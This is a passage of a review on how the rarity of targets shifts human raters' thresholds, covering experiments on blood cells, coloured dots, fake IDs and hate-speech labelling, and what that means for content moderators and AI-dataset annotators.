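Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed the students' answers and found that in both experiments, students missed more of the blasts and wrongly flagged fewer normal cells when blasts were rarer. At a prevalence of 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. Prevalence changed the students' threshold for calling a cell a blast, not their sensitivity, as Trueblood (2021) reports in *Prevalence induced Biases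 in Medical Image Decision-making*.

The students missed half the cancerous cells, or blasts, but they should have missed far more if they only wanted to be right as often as possible. *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2022) reports that they were right about 68% of the time when half the cells were blasts, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.94. At this sensitivity and a prevalence of 10%, the formula puts the best threshold at c = ln(9)/0.94, or about 2.3. That means missing roughly 97% of the blasts, because such weak evidence can hardly ever outweigh odds of nine to one. The calculation is rough, because some of the cells were much easier than others. But it suggests that the students shifted their threshold in the right direction for accuracy, though much less than the formula implies, perhaps because they felt that missing a cancer was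 worse than a false alarm.

These students knew the prevalence, which probably matters a great deal. Levari and colleagues also warned one group that blue dots would become less common, and that group's threshold fell anyway, so knowing that something is rare can't be the whole explanation. However, "less common" is much vaguer than "10% of the next 80 cells", and the students who judged cells had practised on examples with known answers. A harm rater who doesn't know the prevalence and can't find it out may behave differently from these students.

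There is less evidence on professionals. Trueblood and colleagues tested 19 medical laboratory workers, but only at blast prevalences of 50% and 90%. The workers made more false alarms when blasts were common, which fits the pattern but does not directly show that they miss more when blasts are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) later tested professionals at 20% prevalence and found that they missed a larger share of blasts, at least when they received feedback, though the effect was smaller than for novices.

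Trueblood and colleagues also examined why the threshold moved. They used a model in which a person gathers evidence about a cell until the total reaches one of two boundaries, "blast" or "not a blast". Low prevalence could start the total closer to the "not a blast" boundary, so that less evidence is needed to reach it, or it could bias the evidence itself, so that every cell looks a little more normal. Signal detection theory can't separate these effects because both raise c. Prevalence mainly changed the starting point in the students and mainly biased the evidence in the professionals.

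If something similar happens to harm raters, giving novices more time per message should reduce their bias, because a head start matters less the longer a person thinks. A tilt lasts as long as the person looks, so experienced moderators might take all the time they wanted and still see a veiled threat as slightly more innocent than they would have in a queue where harm was more common. This is a guess, since the professionals' result comes from a condition in which blasts were common.

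### Why a majority vote can make it worse

Dataset builders use majority votes to settle disagreements, which is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes. To test this on the blood cells, Epping and colleagues drew seven answers at random for each picture, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. In nearly every condition, the majority made fewer mistakes than the average student. The exceptions were misses at a prevalence of 10% and false alarms at 90%, which became more frequent with more votes.

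The reason is simple if every rater has the same chance p of recognising a harmful item and raters decide independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability p^3, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the one who is wrong, so the second probability is 3p^2(1−p). The majority is therefore right with probability

p^3 + 3p^2(1−p)

This is greater than p when p is above one-half and smaller than p when p is below it. With 51.1% misses, p is 0.489 and the formula gives 0.483, so the vote makes things slightly worse. The table applies the same reasoning to other miss rates and to seven raters:

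| Misses by one rater | Misses by a majority of three | Misses by a majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 78% | 87% |

At the students' actual miss rate, the damage is small, but paying for seven labels instead of one gives no protection against misses. If each rater had missed 30%, seven labels would have cut misses by more than half. The raters' mistakes do not cancel out because everyone who works through the same queue is exposed to the same low prevalence, so adding raters only makes the shared error more consistent.

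Real items also differ in difficulty, so a majority vote can miss more of the hard ones than a single rater would, even when the average rater catches most violations. Suppose 80% of raters recognise an open threat and 20% recognise a veiled one. A majority of seven would catch the open threat 97% of the time and the veiled one 3% of the time. The average miss rate across the two stays at 50%, but nearly all the misses are now veiled threats. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, it will usually list the veiled threat as harmless, with no sign that one rater in five would have flagged it.

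## The case that feedback decides which way the threshold moves

David Levari found that people call more dots blue as blue dots become rare, which appears to contradict Jeremy Wolfe's finding that people miss more weapons as weapons become rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu et al., 2021), an experiment they published with three co-authors, Levari and Wolfe argue that both effects are real and that feedback determines which one occurs. People who are told after each answer whether they were right become more reluctant to report a target as it becomes rare, while people who get no feedback become more willing to report it.

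There had been hints of this in the luggage experiments. According to Caruso and colleagues, Wolfe's team gave feedback after every bag in a 2007 study but not in a very similar one in 2009, and prevalence had a smaller effect in the 2009 study.

### Watching one's answers or one's errors

People who judge items one at a time can keep track of their own answers, but they can only keep track of their errors if somebody points them out. Lyu and colleagues suppose that people try, perhaps without realising it, to behave the same way whether targets are rare or common. If so, tracking their answers and tracking their errors would move their threshold in opposite directions.

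Suppose a rater with a d' of 2 has been working through a queue in which half the items are harmful, and then the share drops to a tenth of the items. If the threshold stays at the midpoint, the rater's "harmful" answers fall from 500 to 227 per 1,000 items. Without feedback, the rater can't tell whether harm has become rarer or they have become too lenient. If they suspect they have become too lenient, they will start to flag borderline items they used to pass.

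With feedback, the same rater hears about 143 false alarms and only 16 misses, although the two used to be equally common. They seem to have become too quick to see harm, so they flag less. The table shows where each correction would end if the rater carried it through, for 1,000 items of which 100 are harmful:

| What the rater does | Threshold | "Harmful" answers | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
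| Keeps the old threshold | 0 | 227 | 16 | 143 |
| Restores the old share of "harmful" answers | −0.87 | 500 | 3 | 403 |
| Makes the two errors equally common again | 0.71 | 100 | 39 | 39 |

In both cases the rater misreads a change in the queue as a change in themselves. But correcting based on errors cuts total mistakes from 159 to 78, close to the minimum of 70, while correcting based on answers raises them to 406.

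### Dots and shapes

To test this, Lyu and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 coloured dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, 50% of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning.

After the drop, people called fewer dots blue across the whole range of colours when they got feedback, but the same people called more dots blue when they didn't. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. The shift was probably smaller without feedback, since its effect size in a pilot was 0.6, compared with 1.2 with feedback. Other changes to the task, such as using red and green instead of blue and purple, did not reverse the direction of the shift.

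However, there is no fact about where blue ends, so the researchers drew a line in the middle of the range and based the feedback on it. People who got feedback were therefore learning the researchers' definition of blue, while the others were free to use their own. This makes it harder to tell whether feedback worked by exposing false alarms or by defining the category. Gold items would both show harm raters their false alarms and teach them what the policy means.

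The second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. The 48 participants saw definitions and examples beforehand, and rounded shapes then fell from 50% to 10% of the shapes shown. With feedback, people again became more reluctant to call a shape rounded. Without feedback, the result depended on which half came first. Those who started without feedback widened the category, as in the first experiment. Those who had already completed the half with feedback did not widen it, and kept answering much as they had at the end of that half, when rounded shapes were rare.

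This complicates the claim that feedback decides which way the threshold moves, because past feedback can apparently prevent widening, although it did not in the dots experiment. People who received feedback in the first half of that experiment began the second half with a higher threshold, but they still lowered it when blue dots became rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep the base rate they learned from feedback and use it for later decisions. Almost every harm rater has had some training with known answers, so people who started without feedback may be a poor model for them.

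Feedback also caused misses that a higher threshold does not fully explain. When targets were rare, people who received feedback missed some of the most obvious ones and answered slightly faster. If harm raters do the same, some of the extra messages they miss will be clearly harmful.

### Skin, blood and broken hips

Outside simple colours and shapes, removing feedback usually stops the threshold from rising, but it seldom produces a clear fall.

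*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) is the study closest to annotation work, because it collected answers through an app on which people label medical images for cash prizes. The 803 participants judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each block had 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas, and people received feedback after every image or not at all. Their threshold was higher when melanomas were rarer if they received feedback, but did not differ reliably if they received none.

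In their 2025 study of blood cells, Lyu and colleagues tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. Everyone judged 360 cells with feedback and 360 without. In each half, the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% after 120 cells, and no participant knew the share. With feedback, regression estimates show that the threshold rose by about 0.59 for novices and 0.26 for professionals. Without feedback, neither group's threshold shifted reliably.

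Zhang and colleagues asked doctors and medical students to look for hip fractures in sets of 50 X-rays. In each set, either 80% or 20% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Participants could get the correct answers only after finishing a set. The study counted radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, who see broken hips daily at work, as specialists and everyone else as novices.

The table gives the average threshold, c, in these three studies when people received no feedback:

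| Task and group | Fall in prevalence | c at higher prevalence | c at lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, app users | 50% to 20% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Blood cells, novices who started without feedback | 50% to 20% | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Blood cells, professionals who started without feedback | 50% to 20% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Blood cells, novices who had feedback first | 50% to 20% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
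| Blood cells, professionals who had feedback first | 50% to 20% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Hip fractures, novices | 80% to 20% | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Hip fractures, specialists | 80% to 20% | −0.07 | 0.05 |

Five of the seven thresholds fell, but none of the changes was significant on its own. The studies may have been too small to detect a slight widening, since the groups who judged blood cells had only 9 to 13 people each. Wolfe's study was much larger, but it was not a fair test of widening because prevalence stayed the same throughout each block. Nobody saw melanomas become rarer partway through a block, and a person whose first block contained few melanomas had no earlier answers to compare with.

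The hip-fracture study does not fit the feedback account well. Specialists had a higher threshold when fractures were rare and novices had a lower one, although neither group received feedback. Zhang and colleagues think that years of practice may have taught the specialists to adjust to how common fractures are. If so, experience can substitute for feedback. But the evidence is weak. The difference between the two groups' shifts was only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither shift was significant by itself. The two sets also contained mostly different X-rays, and the main analysis treated the 58 people who completed both sets as if they were different people. The professionals who judged blood cells showed no such rise without feedback.

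### Fake IDs and road hazards

In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) had students check IDs by comparing 100 pairs of photos, of which 10%, 50% or 90% showed two different people. In an experiment with 83 students, the prevalence of mismatches shifted the threshold for calling an ID fake when students received feedback on every answer or only on their errors, but not when they received none. In the next experiment, which used selfies taken at least a year before the other photo, prevalence affected the threshold even without feedback, but it did not affect accuracy.

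A follow-up, *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021), included bouncers, police officers and border guards. Across three experiments with 78, 704 and 1,462 people, the professionals were as likely as everyone else to accept fake IDs when fakes were rare. Feedback made this worse. In the largest experiment, people who received feedback were less willing to call an ID fake when fakes were rare, and more willing when fakes were common, than people who received none. The same pattern would appear if the threshold of people without feedback had stayed where it was, so the result does not show that they widened their idea of a fake.

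Other studies of face matching without feedback have had mixed results. According to the 2025 review by Lyu and colleagues, Davis and colleagues found a lower threshold when people did not know how rare mismatches were, and Papesh and colleagues found a small shift in the same direction.

Road hazards are the clearest case in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without feedback. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which groups of 16 drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Hazards appeared in half the clips in one session and in 4% in another. Another 48 drivers had rated the danger in every clip from 0 to 1, so Song and Wolfe could measure the threshold as the level of danger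 at which a driver was equally likely to answer "hazard" or "no hazard".

When hazards were rare, this threshold was 0.30 higher with feedback on every answer, 0.23 higher when drivers heard only about hazards they had missed, and 0.13 higher with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues wrongly describe the study as finding the effect only with feedback. The effect without feedback was less than half as large as with feedback on every answer, but still statistically significant. Drivers know from experience that most moments on the road are safe, and Song and Wolfe acknowledge that participants brought such expectations to the study.

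These studies are not fully independent, because Jeremy Wolfe is an author of the studies of dots, skin lesions and blood cells and also worked on the original road experiments. (The Wolfe of "Song and Wolfe" is Benjamin Wolfe.) The studies of fake IDs and broken hips are therefore the main evidence from outside Jeremy Wolfe's group of collaborators. The fake-ID studies support the claim that feedback makes people miss more rare targets, but their evidence about what happens without feedback is less clear.

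### How long feedback lasts

Participants in the skin-lesion study could return over six days, so Wolfe could check whether one block affected the next. After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people's threshold was higher in the next block, however common melanomas were in that block. After a block with feedback and many melanomas, their threshold was lower. Blocks without feedback did not clearly affect later blocks.

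The effects were modest (0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations) but showed no sign of fading. They were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the pattern remained when Wolfe looked only at blocks that began more than two hours apart. He compares the effect to education because people seem to learn something from feedback and retain it.

The threshold they learn from feedback can be wrong for the next queue. In the blood-cell study, novices who had just finished the half with feedback, where blasts had become rare, went straight on to a set in which half the cells were blasts. Their threshold stayed at 0.89, which at their level of sensitivity means missing roughly 70% of the blasts. They did not recover over the next 120 cells, and the professionals also failed to adjust. Harm raters who learn from feedback during a quiet period could respond the same way to a sudden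 wave of abuse if the feedback has stopped by then.

### Feedback in visual search

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports a weaker version of the feedback account. Across 56 effects from 28 studies of visual search, the rise in the threshold when targets were rare was about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every answer (b = −0.97 in units of Hedges' g, 95% interval −1.86 to −0.08). But the interval almost reaches zero, and most of the comparison is between experiments that may also have differed in other ways.

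This estimate also implies that the threshold rose without feedback. The average shift across all the studies was −1.80, and even if every study had given feedback, subtracting its contribution would leave about −0.83. In visual search, feedback seems to change the size of the shift but not its direction. This may be because the targets are usually clear. Most people agree on what a gun looks like, so a searcher who finds few guns has little reason to wonder whether their idea of a gun has become too narrow.

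Feedback at the end of a block, such as a score for the last 100 items, showed no effect (b = 0.14, interval −0.27 to 0.55). Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback may have to be immediate, but only six estimates involved block feedback, all from one publication. This matters because moderators probably get summary scores more often than a verdict after every message.

### Knowing the rate without feedback

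A simple rule about feedback cannot explain every result. Trueblood's students knew the exact share of blasts and got no feedback, and they raised their threshold. Levari and colleagues warned some people that blue dots would become rarer. Those people also got no feedback, but they lowered their threshold.

The difference may be that an exact figure tells people how often they should expect to answer "yes". A student who knows that 10% of the cells are blasts has no reason to worry about answering "not a blast" most of the time. A person who knows only that blue dots will decrease can't tell whether they are now seeing half as many or a tenth as many, so they may still suspect they have become too strict. On this view, which way the threshold moves depends on whether people know the base rate, and feedback is one way of learning it.

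Lyu and colleagues lean towards this explanation in their 2025 paper. They point out that radiologists, who know how rare cancer is, miss more cases even without feedback. They also cite an experiment by Littlefair and colleagues, who gave three groups of radiologists different information about prevalence and then showed them all the same chest X-rays. The information affected how well the radiologists recognised healthy patients.

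But the explanation is not yet established, because the two experiments differed in other ways. The students' earlier practice with feedback could by itself have prevented widening, as in the experiment with shapes. Whether a cell is a blast is also a matter of fact in a way that the boundary of blue is not. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use one task and vary only what people are told, giving some an exact percentage, some a vague warning and some nothing.

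### Moderators with and without feedback

The competing accounts differ most in their predictions for a moderator who gets no feedback. The original dots experiments suggest that this moderator will flag milder messages as harm becomes rare, while the luggage experiments suggest that they will miss more violations. The feedback account predicts that the moderator will flag milder messages only if they don't know how common harm is. If they see the rate on a dashboard, or have learned it over several months, they should miss more violations instead.

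The applied studies suggest that any widening would be small. However, Lyu and colleagues noted in 2025 that widening has been most reliable for categories without a clear standard, such as "blue" or "unethical". A rule against "demeaning" content probably has a less clear standard than a rule against posting someone's home address, so a moderator's threshold could fall for the first rule and stay the same for the second.

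A constant supply of gold items resembles the experiments with feedback, so the moderator should miss more of the harmful items as they become rare, at least if the gold items contain the same share of harm as the queue. If half the gold items are harmful, they would give the impression that harm is common, and the threshold might not rise. In Wolfe's study, blocks with feedback and 50% melanomas lowered the threshold in the next block. But gold items make up only part of a queue, and the effect of such incomplete feedback was unknown when Lyu and colleagues published their experiments in 2021.

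The effect of occasional audits is even harder to predict. If feedback works only when it is immediate, a monthly accuracy score will make little difference. But if a short period of feedback can affect decisions days later, an audit in which the moderator reviews individual mistakes could shift the threshold for some time.

The direction would also depend on which mistakes people find out about. Weatherford and colleagues observed in 2020 that people who check IDs often learn when they have rejected a genuine one, because its owner produces another document, but rarely learn when they have accepted a fake. Similarly, a user who loses an account unfairly can appeal, but a moderator may never learn about a threat they missed. A moderator who tracks their errors would therefore hear mostly about false alarms and keep raising the threshold, even if the share of harmful messages in the queue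 stayed the same.

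## Whether the concept of harm changes or only the comparison with recent items

Suppose a moderator who gets no feedback starts flagging milder messages because harmful ones have become rare, then moves to a queue with more harmful messages. If the moderator's concept of harm has changed, the new standard should persist in the new queue. If the moderator was only comparing each message with recent ones, the shift should fade as worse messages appear. A platform would have to retrain moderators to correct a changed concept, but it could correct a comparison effect by changing the mix of messages in the queue.

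Levari and colleagues called their finding "concept change", but none of their experiments returned people to the original mix of items or gave them a different task afterwards. Their explanation is closer to a change in comparison than a change in the concept. They argue that if most behaviour becomes less aggressive, some acts will seem more aggressive than they used to because the acts around them are milder.

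### Position and rank

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, turns this idea into a formula. A person judges an item partly by its position between the mildest and the most severe items they have seen, and partly by its rank, meaning the share of those items that are milder:

judged severity = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank

Position and rank both run from 0 to 1, and the weight w determines how much position counts.

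Suppose messages vary in severity from 0 to 10, w is 0.5, and the rater calls a message harmful when its judged severity is above 0.5. If the messages are spread evenly over the scale, one of severity 5 is halfway along the range and worse than half of the others, so the boundary is at 5. Now the upper half of the scale shrinks to 6% of the queue, which was the final share of blue dots in the original experiments. A message of severity s below 5 still has the position s/10. But 94% of the messages are now crowded between 0 and 5, so its rank is 0.94 × s/5. The boundary is where

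0.5 × s/10 + 0.5 × 0.94 × s/5 = 0.5

which gives an s of about 3.5. The rater now flags a message of severity 4 that would have passed before, although the formula and the cut of 0.5 are the same.

If the rare 6% also come to include much worse messages, spread evenly from 5 up to 20, the position of a message becomes s/20 while the ranks below 5 stay the same. The boundary then returns to about 4.2. How far it moves in each case depends on the weight:

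| Weight on position (w) | Boundary when the upper half falls to 6% | Boundary when the rare items also reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rank only) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 (position only) | 5.0 | 10.0 |

With a weight of 0.8, a few extreme messages make the rater more lenient than they were at the start. A platform that occasionally showed its raters extreme messages to keep their judgments stable could therefore make them too lenient, and it would not know the weight in advance.

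The theory also implies that a thorough filter could shift judgments more than the experiments did. In the experiments, the bluest dots became rare but never disappeared, so the range stayed the same. A filter that deletes every message above severity 7 also shortens the range. If the remaining messages are evenly spread, the boundary drops from 5 to 3.5 whatever the relative weight of range and rank, because 3.5 is the midpoint of both.

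### Widening the range

In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), David Levari tested the role of the range. Albrecht and Spektor report that he widened the range of the category that was becoming rare so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position, and that this reduced or removed the shift in judgments.

This is probably the best evidence that people compare each item with recent ones. It also counts against the idea that people without feedback just try to keep their share of "yes" answers constant. Someone doing that would have no reason to react to a few extreme items, as long as the rare category stayed equally rare.

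Colour borders show a similar pattern. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* found that the hue at which people switch from one colour name to another moved with the range of hues on display, but only part of the way. It concludes that the border is a statistical decision boundary rather than a fixed anchor. However, because the shift was only partial, people may also rely on a stored idea of the colour.

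The body-size experiments suggest more strongly that people bring a standard with them. Sean Devine told Transparent Replications that his team had expected the most ambiguous picture to be the one in the middle of the set, with a body mass index of 19.79, partly because of the range of pictures available. But the women were least certain about bodies with an index between roughly 23 and 32. The World Health Organization's category of "overweight" starts at 25, so the women had apparently not worked out what "overweight" meant from the pictures alone. Comparison could still explain their answers if the cut were higher than 0.5, but then something outside the set would have to determine the cut.

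People with a firm standard of this kind may rely less on comparison with recent items. In Ammalainen and Eppinger's experiment, more confident people made fewer false alarms after the change. So did people who, according to a model of their decisions, needed more evidence before answering. Both correlations fit the idea that people rely on recent items when they are unsure what a category means.

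### A bias in every answer

Robert Wilson proposed a rival account in a 2018 preprint, *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change*. He reanalysed the original data with a model in which each answer depends on the current item, the items before it and the answers before it. Devine and colleagues give his equation, which for a harm rater amounts to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + βf·f + βF·F + βC·C

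Here p is the probability of answering "harmful" and f is the severity of the current message. F and C are sums of the earlier severities and the earlier answers, with recent ones counting more. The four β values are weights estimated from the person's behaviour, and β0 is their general leaning towards one answer. People judge a message by contrast with earlier ones, so it looks worse after a mild one. They also tend to repeat their earlier answers, which counteracts this effect.

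Wilson found these biases even when prevalence did not change. In a balanced queue they roughly cancel out, because a borderline message follows severe messages as often as mild ones. When harm is rare, nearly every borderline message follows mild ones, so the biases add up in the same direction. Wilson could therefore estimate the biases while prevalence was constant and use them to predict the size of the shift when prevalence fell. If this also works for text, a platform could use an ordinary week of answers to identify which raters a new filter is likely to affect.

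Range-frequency theory and Wilson's model can both explain the shift without a lasting change in the concept, but they predict different effects from extreme items. In the example above, the average severity of the queue falls from 5 to 2.8 when the upper half shrinks to 6%. Adding rare items up to severity 20 raises the average only to 3.1. If a rater compared each message with the average of earlier ones, these rare items would therefore reduce the shift by about a seventh. Range-frequency theory with equal weights implies a reduction of almost half. Levari's later result is easier to explain with range-frequency theory, unless widening the range in his experiment also raised the average substantially.

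The speed of the shift may not distinguish between the accounts. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the shift for "blue", which the online replication failed to do. Range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory both predicted the shift's size and time course. Criterion-setting theory is a 1984 model that, like Wilson's, describes how one judgment influences the next.

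Wilson's model also had problems when Devine and colleagues applied it to their younger and older adults. If the biases don't depend on prevalence, people whose blue dots became rare should have had the same weights as people whose blue dots did not. But the tendency to repeat earlier answers was clearly stronger in the group whose blue dots became rare (p < 0.0001), even though the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random. On the research proposals, the older adults shifted less than the younger ones, but the model showed no notable difference between them. Something the model leaves out must have contributed, perhaps the longer time the older adults took over each proposal.

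Sequence effects could also help explain why feedback reverses the shift. Jones, Love and Maddox distinguish the effects of earlier items on perception from their effects on decisions. People who learn the right answer after each guess tend to choose whichever answer was right last time. When harm is rare, that answer is nearly always "harmless", so feedback would make people more likely to miss harm. Without feedback, people can repeat only their own answers, and the contrast with milder messages may have the stronger effect.

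### Whether the shift carries over to a new queue

A direct test would give raters a queue in which harmful items are rare, then move them to a balanced queue without feedback and measure how quickly their threshold returns to its earlier level. None of these studies did this with harmful text, so the evidence about how long the shift lasts is indirect.

Range-frequency theory does not settle whether the concept changes or only the comparison, because it does not specify how many earlier items people use for comparison. When the rater in the example moves from the sparse queue to a balanced one, the speed of the boundary's recovery depends on this number. If the rater compares each message with the last 100, the boundary will rise from 3.5 to 4.1 after 50 messages and return to 5 after 100. If the rater draws on several months of messages, the same recovery could take weeks, and a manager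 would struggle to distinguish it from a changed concept. Albrecht and Spektor similarly note that theories of this kind do not establish whether categories change permanently or only while the context lasts.

Estimates from Wilson's model suggest that earlier answers influence judgments only briefly. In the dots task, the weight of an earlier answer roughly halved with each new dot. If the weight of earlier messages fades at a similar rate, most of the shift would be gone within about ten messages. The shift might also be weaker among raters who spend several minutes on each item, which would fit the smaller shifts in slower tasks.

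*Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026) examines how few items people need to form ratings on a single scale. If a small sample is enough, a rater could adapt quickly to a new queue. But if the earliest items count for more than later ones, as the title suggests, the mix of items a rater sees on the first morning could have a lasting influence on later ratings.

In the original body-size experiment, the shift did not extend to the women's judgments of their own bodies, which they made before and after the main task by choosing the picture most like themselves. If their concept of "overweight" had changed, it should have applied to their own bodies too. But this was a weak test, because the shift only affects borderline cases and many of the women would not have been borderline.

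Training people in a category first does not reliably prevent the shift. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments by Plate and colleagues in which adults and children learned consistent boundaries between emotions from feedback. When the feedback stopped and the mix of emotions changed, their boundaries moved substantially. In the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, by contrast, earlier feedback did prevent widening. Evidently, at least for some categories, people can learn a standard and still judge by comparison once feedback stops.

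The comparison may affect how items look as well as what people call them. Mühlbauer also asked people to judge how similar colours were, without naming any category. Their judgments differed depending on whether 50% or 90% of the colours came from one category. If the same is true of messages, asking raters how bad a message is, instead of whether it is harmful, would not be enough to remove the influence of the other messages in the queue.

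### A network that learns from its errors

Albrecht and Spektor asked whether the shift could arise just from learning a category while its frequency changes. They trained a small LSTM, a type of neural network that reads items in order and keeps some memory of earlier ones. It had a single recurrent unit and received sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers above 0.5 usually belonged to one category and numbers below it to the other. Halfway through the 1,000 training examples, the share of numbers above 0.5 dropped from about 50% to 10%. During training, the network adjusted itself to reduce its errors against the correct labels.

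In a test with the same scarcity and no feedback, the network found 61% of the items in the rare category and nearly all of those in the common one. Only about 1% of the items it put in the rare category did not belong there. People who widen a category, by contrast, find nearly all the rare items but also include many that do not belong. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning to reduce errors favours the common category, and that the shift in people's judgments requires something more, such as an internal form of feedback.

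The conclusion is plausible because the best threshold also rises when a category becomes rare, but the network adds little support for it. The network learned from correct labels, much like people who have had feedback, and those people also often become more reluctant to report rare items. Larger networks and longer sequences gave similar results, but every version sorted single numbers, a task that doesn't involve interpreting a vague word.

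The network clearly did not widen the rare category, but the 61% may not show that its boundary moved at all. Albrecht and Spektor drew the training labels at random from a steep S-shaped curve, so some numbers just below 0.5 were labelled as the rare category. If they labelled the test items the same way, about 15.5% of them should have that label, with 9.3% from the upper half and 6.2% from the lower half. A network with its boundary at 0.5 would identify only those in the upper half, which are 60% of the rare items. The published table lists 161 rare items out of 999, or 16%, which fits this explanation much better than the 10% expected if the midpoint determined every label, as the paper's description of the test implies.

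### When judging by context is a mistake

Levari and colleagues write that the shift "occurred when it should not have". Their contrast between ripe bananas and violent crimes seems to depend on the purpose of the judgment. A shopper who needs to take some bananas home can settle for the best ones available, but a police officer doesn't need to find a certain number of assaults and should make fewer arrests in a peaceful month.

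People use the word "harmful" both to rank items against each other and to judge them against a fixed standard. A reviewer who has time to act on only 50 reports a day should pick the worst 50, even if some of them would not have made the list in a worse week. A red-team scorer who compares this month's model with last month's needs a fixed threshold, because a moving one hides the improvement the developer is trying to measure. Levari and colleagues are describing the second kind of case when they warn that people who reduce a problem may fail to notice their own success.

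Comparing with recent items is often a good habit. Jones and colleagues mention the argument that giving extra weight to recent events is an adaptation to changing environments. Levari and colleagues suggest that the need to hold a concept constant may be recent in evolutionary terms, and that the brain is poorly equipped for it. This would explain why asking people to be consistent has so little effect, but it does not make comparison with recent items the right way to apply a fixed rule.

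A defender of the raters could reply that "harmful" is as vague as "tall". No fact determines exactly where tallness begins, and a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. On this view, a rater who passes a message in May and flags it in June has changed standards but was not wrong about the message either time. Levari and colleagues allow for a similar change of standards in society. An American dictionary of 1960 defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while people today may apply the word to asking somebody where they are from. The researchers take no position on whether such expansions are good or bad. An expansion might be reasonable if, for example, a school that has stopped fights turns its attention to insults.

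But a school can debate and announce a broader rule before punishing anyone, whereas a rater whose threshold drifts applies a broader rule that nobody chose. The review queue is also the wrong standard for judging a message, because its mix depends largely on filters and sampling, which don't affect how much an insult hurt the person who read it.

Whether a shift is a mistake also depends on what the rater has agreed to do. The students who could win a bonus for judging the same shade consistently still shifted their threshold. They failed at what they were asked to do, even though nobody can say exactly where blue begins. A moderator who agrees to apply a written policy makes the same mistake if their threshold shifts. But a rater who is asked only whether a message feels harmful can shift and still answer honestly, because the message may really feel worse after a hundred pleasant ones.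 The mistake then is to compare that rater's answers with answers from a different queue as if both used the same scale.

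## What is known about people who rate harmful text

In content moderation, toxicity labelling and the scoring of AI models, no published experiment seems to have given raters the same messages in queues with different shares of harmful content and compared their thresholds for calling a message harmful. This is the main gap in the evidence. The closest laboratory study is the one in which Harvard students approved or rejected research proposals, and the evidence on harmful text itself is indirect.

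Platforms could probably use their own records to work out how the frequency of harmful content affects raters' judgments, but the figures they publish are not enough. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that when takedowns of hate speech increase, outsiders cannot tell whether there was more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. A change in the raters' threshold could also explain the increase. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four large public collections of labels for harmful language and found that none recorded which batch an item belonged to, so it is hard to reconstruct what else a rater was reading at the time.

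### Neighbours who saw fewer offensive posts

The largest similar field test involved users rather than raters. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, hid posts from one group of members if an automatic filter scored them as toxic, and showed another group everything. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) compared 50,000 members from each group and found that the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. If people become stricter as offensive posts become rare, the members with the filter should have reported milder posts. The number of posts they reported did not change relative to the other group (p = 0.909).

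This is weak evidence that their threshold stayed the same. Without the filter, only about 6 in every 10,000 posts viewed were offensive, so the filter could change the share very little. Members also hardly ever reported a post (0.003 each, on average, in the filtered group), and the trial would probably have missed even a doubling in reports. The number of reports could also have stayed constant while the threshold shifted, if the filter removed some posts that members would have reported and they reported milder ones instead.

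### Fifty tweets in a row

Raters' answers can drift even when the mix of items does not change. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings from 908 Americans, who each judged a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The tweets were in random order, so later ones were on average no milder than earlier ones. Yet raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

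These effects are small. In earlier work by the same group, putting the two questions about a tweet on separate screens changed the rates by five to seven points. The group also tested five layouts of the task, and the decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of layout and question.

Beck and colleagues consider several explanations for the decline. Earlier tweets might change how annotators see later ones, annotators might improve with practice, or they might get tired and settle for an answer that is good enough. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom by elimination, mainly because the decline followed no clear pattern across the layouts, while everyone had the same number of tweets to label. The analysis did not compare the labels with correct answers, so it can't show whether people became more lenient or just less careful.

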